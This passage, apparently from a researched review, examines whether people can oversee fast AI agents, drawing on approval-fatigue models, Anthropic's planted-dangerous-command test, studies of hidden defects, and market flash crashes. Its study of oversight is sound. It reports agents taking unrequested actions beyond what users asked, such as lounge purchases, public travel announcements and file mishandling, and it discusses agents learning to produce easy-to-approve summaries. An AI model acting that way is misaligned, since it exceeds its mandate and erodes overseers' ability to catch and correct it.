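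Overload may not be the whole explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but reviewed a smaller share of the others as signs of automation increased. If reviewers were only short of time, they would probably neglect their colleagues' code too. They may trust agents more than colleagues, or feel less obliged to respond to agents.

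In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. Elsewhere, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human authors. So people can restore review after neglecting it. Volunteer maintainers can also reject contributions, which is harder for an employee whose boss has set a target for merged changes.

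### When more review makes things worse

The queueing formula treats the reviewer as equally good all day. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models one who tires. A guard program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100, and sends those at or above a chosen score to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests so far:

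*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

*C* is the number of requests the reviewer can review before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this model on 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard to judge, and had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Sending few actions to the reviewer let dangerous ones through without a check, while sending many wore the reviewer out. The best policy lay in between:

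| Requests before tiring | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, never takes a break and gets worse at a constant rate, and one person judged which actions counted as dangerous. The percentages therefore can't be used to predict how well people in a real office would catch agents' mistakes. Finding that out would require experiments.

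Sending the reviewer fewer requests helps in this model only because the guard is better than chance at recognising safe actions. Even the exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so if the guard chose at random which actions to let through, every skipped review would lower the expected number of catches, even with less fatigue. An employer who cuts the number of approvals without a decent way to sort them would tire the reviewer less but miss more dangerous actions.

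### Tightly coupled systems

Agents also act on one another's results. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refunds the 400 customers and marks their parcels as returned. A second agent, which manages stock, then adds 400 items to the inventory, and a third cancels the next delivery because the shelves appear to be full. By the time a clerk spots the refunds, the delivery has already been cancelled. Reversing the refunds won't restore it, and the clerk may not know that the two are connected.

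The sociologist Charles Perrow described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex, unplanned ways and are tightly coupled, meaning there is so little slack that one failure quickly sets off the next. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that a normal accident differs from the failure of a single part because the operators can't understand what is happening. In terms of Wiener's condition, complexity lengthens the time to notice and decide, while coupling shortens the time until harm.

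In the book's account, an organisation also can't reduce coupling and complexity at the same time. Splitting control among many units loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising control reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how Maas applied the theory to AI in 2018, pointing to the systems' opacity and the speed at which they interact. One remedy that follows is to limit that speed, for instance by having the purchasing agent wait until morning before it acts on new stock figures.

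According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious management failures and thought them avoidable, so he did not count them as normal accidents. Other researchers doubted that accidents were inevitable even in complex systems. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes studies by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators of organisations that run hazardous technology and avoid accidents. Their work suggests that good organisation can compensate for much of a system's complexity, though a long run without accidents doesn't prove that one is impossible.

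*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying Perrow's theory to a particular system requires an account of how its parts interact. The theory therefore doesn't show that agents are dangerous in general. An agent that drafts emails for a person to send is loosely coupled to everything else. The three shop agents are tightly coupled only because somebody let each one act immediately on the others' records.

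### The argument from competition

Competition may push companies to stop waiting for review, even when review is useful. For example, two shops might both use agents to improve their websites. If one stops reviewing changes and releases them a day sooner, it may win customers from the other, which then has a reason to stop as well. Both might prefer that everyone kept reviewing, but neither gains by being the only one to do so.

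In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) writes that feedback on a pull request routinely takes more than 24 hours, and calls this delay an increasingly unacceptable "tax" on software teams. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design and legally regulated code, and leave the rest to agents.

The argument depends on who is harmed by mistakes and how soon. If the faster shop's checkout page breaks, it loses sales within the hour, and the rival that checked gains an advantage. If the mistake exposes customers' addresses and nobody finds out for two years, the shop keeps the benefit of its speed while customers suffer much of the harm. Competition is therefore likely to weaken review most where harm comes late or falls on outsiders, which is also where customers and managers are least likely to notice the change.

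There is better evidence of pressure inside companies than of competition between them. The doubling target that He and colleagues studied came from the company's chief technology officer. They also mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Executives may set such policies because they fear their rivals, but neither case shows that a company lost business by reviewing carefully.

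### Actions that people can undo

The simplest reply to Wiener is that many actions are reversible. People can usually undo a change to a draft, a price on a website or shared code, which gives them more time to notice a mistake. Reversibility also shortens the queue. If 54 of the shop's 60 hourly requests are easy to undo and go ahead without approval, the reviewer gets six an hour, and the average wait is half a minute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and people for irreversible ones.

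But somebody still has to notice the mistake, and the owner of the bottle factory didn't. Undoing mistakes also takes work. The shop could ask one customer to return a mistaken refund, but 400 requests would keep a clerk busy for days, and some customers would refuse. Actions can become harder to undo as other systems respond to them. The stock agent's entry was easy to correct until the purchasing agent acted on it, so tight coupling can eliminate the extra time that reversibility gives reviewers.

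### Rules in place of approvals

People can also do their slow thinking before the machine starts, as Wiener wanted, by setting rules for software to apply. Software can enforce a $100 cap on each refund as fast as the agent acts and without fatigue, so nobody has to rush to intervene or work through a queue of refunds.

A rule can only prevent what its author thought of. The $100 cap would allow all 400 mistaken refunds if each were for $84, at a cost of $33,600. A second rule limiting the day's total to $2,000 would stop the agent after 23. Besanson acknowledges that if the rules miss a type of harmful action, the system will follow them perfectly and still do the harm. Perrow's argument is hardest to answer here, because the accidents he described come from interactions that nobody foresaw.

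Rules can also limit the number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the company must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that such a cap makes the company decide openly which requests get a person's attention, instead of letting the quality of review decline unnoticed. The cap makes the volume condition hold by design, but it sacrifices speed. A shop that limits its agents to 24 requests an hour when they could send 60 uses less than half of their capacity, which brings back the pressure from managers and rivals.

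### Faster checking

Language models can also speed up review. An automated reviewer can read a change at any hour, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes AI models that score a piece of code in about 30 milliseconds. This is the best reply to the argument from Amdahl's law, because review is a bottleneck only while it is slow. Monperrus goes further and calls human review of agents' code a dead end, because people approve whatever looks right and can't keep up. He also concedes that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and he offers no new experiment measuring how often it would.

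When a person still has to approve the result, repairs count toward the time a task takes. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which people need an hour to do a task by hand. With AI, they spend half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that takes a long time to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But when one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it, because an occasional long repair delays every task queued behind it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, a rate at which people working by hand would be near their limit.

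Suppose an assistant reads the shop's requests first and cuts each human review from two minutes to 30 seconds. One person could then check 120 an hour, enough for the 60 that arrive. But if one request in ten later comes back and takes the reviewer 20 minutes to fix, each request takes 2.5 minutes on average, more than the original two. To keep up with 60 an hour, the reviewer needs fewer than one in 40 to come back.

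## Do people catch an agent's mistakes when they are asked to approve its actions?

People often miss an agent's mistakes even when it can't act without their approval. In one test, more than 1,000 participants stopped only about one dangerous command in seven, though people in other tests did much better. This may be partly due to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many mostly harmless actions, and partly due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Real reviewers miss a lot from the beginning, whereas Turan modeled them as starting out perfect and then tiring.

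### How people supervise agents in everyday use

Some of the best field data come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. In late 2025, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

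Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. The company therefore argues against rules that would make people approve every action.

Another possible explanation for the same numbers is that people check less. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that somebody caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone watches. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than greater trust in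 the agent. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing how many mistakes went by without an interruption, which Anthropic did not measure.

The company also examined 998,481 tool calls made through the service other developers use to build on its models. Claude classified each call from its context. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step takes longer. These figures are upper limits on the human involvement visible in the calls, because Claude sometimes classified a call as involving a person when it didn't. But customers may also check the results later, where Anthropic can't see it.

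Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. This supports the argument that people can usually undo an agent's mistakes. But that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and Anthropic looked at each action in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over a series of harmless-looking steps.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

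By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they clearly read some requests, though people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the permission system or set it to stop prompting them about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

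To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI check that can approve or block actions in a person's place.

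| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Some of those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session people approved about five in six dangerous commands.

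People probably catch more mistakes on their own projects than they did in this test, because a tester has little to lose if a command deletes somebody else's practice files. Testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, but probably not enough to make up for the low stakes. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier would have stopped in this test.

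The company also had an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers, and it told customers that teams using the classifier finish about 25% more pull requests. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant confirmation doesn't make people behave safely, but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. Willison, a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have stopped such attacks.

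Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm.

### When the request is easier to understand

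People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who worked outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. They spent about eight seconds on each decision (142 seconds in total).

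Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, so people had reason to stay alert. People had also just answered questions about what they would let an agent do.

The wording of approval prompts probably matters a good deal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that most prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever the script contains. The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in human review had contributed to 105. In 80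 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports don't show how often approval prevents trouble.

Some people in Yan's experiment would not have considered the extra actions mistakes. For example, of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent make an unrequested call to confirm the flight, which a real user might want, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

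The experiment also raises doubts about whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. A second group of participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They may have felt safer after setting the rules, but Yan did not test this. Yan also placed some extra participants directly in this group instead of assigning them at random.

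In a third group, an AI model handled eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, which people still approved 46% of the time. Referring the right actions is therefore not enough to ensure that people refuse them.

### Mistakes in work that looks finished

Instead of approving each step, people can let the agent work and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each used an agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a supplied set of checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

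Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 in the second round. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Asking it to "check the code" or rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

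| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way that missed the defect | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Found it with a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

So people made an effort in most tasks, but they often checked the wrong thing. In the second round they were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose their checks better and understood the results better.

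Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that looking longer helps. Participants also decided for themselves when each task was finished, and those who stopped after six minutes mostly did so because they believed the code was right.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, since people fixed 75% of those in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

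A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. If this holds up, a reliable agent would lead people to stop checking its work. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants were no more likely to fix hidden defects that came anywhere after a visible failure than those that came before it.

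Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when they read a record of an agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but the accuracy of their judgments hardly changed.

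### Careful with the code, less careful with the commands

Developers who read an agent's code closely may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

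Reviewing code before release can't catch every harmful command, because a command may delete data or send a password to a stranger without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers were least likely to approve carelessly when an agent asked to read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often did. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done, so many would struggle to find out later what they had approved.

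Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

The survey results are mixed evidence for Anthropic's claim that experienced users move to a different kind of oversight. In support of the claim, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more freedom were also more likely to approve actions without close review, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. That looks more like less oversight overall, at least for some of them.

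All of this relies on what developers said about themselves. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought is also sensible, so a careless-sounding answer doesn't always describe a mistake.

### The ironies of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how the more an automated industrial system can do by itself, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is going on. They are left to watch the system and take over when it fails, which may be the hardest part of the job. As the system becomes more reliable, they also get less practice at catching the remaining failures.

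The same could happen at the online shop. A clerk who has approved an agent's refunds for two years may have forgotten how to calculate a refund when a customer returns half of an order bought with a discount code. The agent is most likely to need help with unusual orders like this.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Good oversight needs attention, knowledge of the work and an understanding of what the agent is doing at the time. These abilities fade in people who mostly approve an agent's work, because they get less practice.

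The paper adds that this could in turn affect the agents, because companies often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward agents for confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This could happen without the agents intending to deceive anyone.

The argument is plausible, but most of its evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation and of people using AI for other work, including one that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that Bainbridge's evidence came from industry before modern AI, and that applying it to code review is an analogy. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that the field as a whole consists mostly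 of theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. A direct test would be to follow the same reviewers for months and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors over time.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved in their second round, which supports the objection. But they had just learned which of their solutions were wrong, whereas someone who approves a hidden mistake at work may not find out for months.

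Mitchell and colleagues argue that clearer explanations and better logs would help but would not solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention that a tired reviewer lacks, and a wrong explanation can create false trust. One example is the display that made people faster and more confident but no more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to change how people work, for instance by having them regularly do the task without AI.

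The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown this, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that training on people's approval can't fix the problem if those people have stopped checking. It is harder to dismiss the weaker objection that an automated check only has to be better than a tired person to replace them. In Anthropic's test, it was far better. People would still have to decide what the check should block and deal with the dangerous actions it misses.

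### Does time pressure make people miss more?

The studies so far provide little evidence about the effect of speed, because none varied how much time people had to decide. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test concerns volume, the brief alertness after a visible failure concerns trust, and the difference between beginners and advanced programmers concerns skill. In the developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, but this is also mainly about volume.

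Other researchers have varied time directly, though not with agents. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. In an experiment with 316 people, some saw timers that urged them to finish each puzzle within a minute. The researchers measured how often people followed advice that was not the best:

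| When people saw the advice | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 41% | 59% |
| After giving their own answer | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds and made people significantly more likely to follow bad advice. The increase was smaller when people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. In an earlier experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without timers, and there was no significant increase. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared, which would have hidden some of the timer's effect.

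Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In about 7% of the second-round estimates, staff gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. The rate was the same with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates in each case).

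But when it did happen, the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points instead of 19. The AI still improved the experts' estimates overall. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that people gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure and that more experienced staff relied on it less.

Earlier research was also mixed. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. With less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the advice less, perhaps because keeping their own answer was quickest. People facing an approval prompt usually haven't formed their own answer, and approving is the quickest way to continue, so time pressure is more likely to make them accept a mistake. However, nobody in these experiments was approving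 an agent's actions.

A countdown also poorly imitates how speed affects most reviewers. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' real deadlines come from the number of specimens they have to get through. Approving an agent's work is similar, because an agent that needs permission usually waits for an answer. A faster agent makes its next request sooner but doesn't reduce the time available to review the current one.

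## What has happened in trading, cyber-security and war, where decisions already run at machine speed?

For years, computers have placed most of the orders on US stock markets without human approval. Regulators have published detailed accounts of the worst accidents, which involved conventional software with fixed rules, not language models. Language models are now used in cyber-security and war, but much less is public about their use there.

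### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their findings.

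Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the share prices of 500 large US companies, so investors who own shares can sell it to protect themselves against a fall. The company used a program that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

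The rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
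|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell too, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders exchange over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-Mini soon starts to recover |
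| About 2:45 | Many share-trading systems stop themselves, and some shares keep falling |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The trouble in individual shares began when people got involved again. Many firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew. Some others traded by hand but could follow only part of the market as volume rose almost tenfold. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny.

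The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The damage was smaller than the alarm suggested, because over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

Explaining the crash took much longer than the crash itself. Regulators released their full findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their account was incomplete. In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of adding to the pressure with large orders he didn't intend to fill.

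Speed was probably part of the cause. The same fund company had made a similar sale before, using some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours, while the sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. But markets were also under more stress that day, and the instruction set no minimum price. A slower program with the same instruction could still have sold at bad prices.

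### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new orders carried the signal that had once activated that code. The code used to count the shares it had traded so that it could stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never tested the code again.

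At 8:01 a.m., Knight's system began sending staff automatic emails that identified an error in the order software. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading opened, the eighth server sent orders without stopping. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen had no automatic alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

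It took Knight about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight's trading moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so other investors paid too much or received too little.

Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once, and the 45 minutes it lasted were long enough to disconnect a server. They spent that time deciding what to do, because Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no clear guidance on when to leave the market. The system traded so fast that the delay cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute.

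Knight's account had a limit of $2 million, but the firm hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. A working automatic limit would have stopped the trading almost immediately, because Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion in total. The SEC also found that having a second person check the installation could have averted the accident. That check would have taken place before the market opened, when nobody was in a hurry.

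### Price jumps that people cannot catch

Other market events are too fast for people. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, an early version of work they published in 2013, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for jumps that lasted less than 1.5 seconds and moved the price by more than 0.8% in at least ten steps in the same direction. They found 18,520, or at least a dozen per trading day. In many activities, people need about a second to notice something and react, and a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

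The sizes of the longer jumps followed a pattern common in market prices, but the pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included jumps shorter than about a second. They concluded that people drop out at this speed, leaving only machines in the market. Their model of such a market has *N* traders who choose among 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> strategies based on the last *m* price moves. A very fast program has no time to process much information, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 1,000 programs will often crowd into the same one and buy or sell together without coordinating. Price swings then grow in proportion to *N*, rather than to √*N* as they do when there are more strategies than traders.

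Later data suggest a simpler cause for many of the jumps. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, examined 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines accounted for 444 in one day, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. The largest price changes often involved few shares, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before the jumps began. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel orders, which leaves a range of prices at which nobody is offering to trade, and the next order is then filled at a price beyond that range. People can place and cancel orders too, so slowing down the computers wouldn't necessarily prevent such jumps, although they happen too fast for people to stop.

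### Trading halts and off-switches

Exchanges can give people time to react by suspending trading for a set period after prices move too far, which is called a trading halt or circuit breaker. The best-known success is the five-second pause in E-Mini futures in 2010. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the E-Mini reopened at 1056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. CME Group pointed out that share trading had no such pause and share prices continued to fall steeply.

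This is good evidence but not proof, because it comes from a company describing its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without it. Five seconds is too short for people to investigate anything. The pause seems to have worked mainly by letting buy orders accumulate while the selling stopped.

Some pauses did harm that same afternoon. Each firm that paused its own system acted sensibly, but so many did so at once that almost nobody was left to buy. Market-wide circuit breakers existed, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them.

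Regulators responded with a five-minute pause for any covered share that moved by 10% within five minutes, which they later replaced with price bands. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt and suspended it after four trading days. The halt had twice shut the market for the day, and investors seemed to be rushing to sell before another one could stop them.

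Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have an off-switch that can immediately cancel all their open orders, which stops one firm without stopping the whole market. In the US, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* require futures exchanges to have risk controls that check every electronic order before it trades. Brokers that trade shares must have similar controls.

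There is little direct evidence on how well these controls work, partly because a limit that blocks a runaway program leaves no accident to study. Knight's case shows that the rule isn't enough, since the SEC's requirement had applied to the firm for about a year before its accident, and the firm's own review had concluded that it complied. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

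### Language models as traders

So far, language models make few trading decisions by themselves. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (June 2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk jobs such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden was more concerned about many agents reacting to the same event in the same way than about how fast one agent acts.

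Early experiments offer some reassurance that language models are less likely than people to copy other investors. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat classic experiments in which investors each receive some private information and can also see what others have done. People often ignore their own information and follow the crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that in one of these experiments the models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. Hansen and Lee also found that different settings could induce the models to herd, and nobody has tested whether they herd more when markets are under stress.

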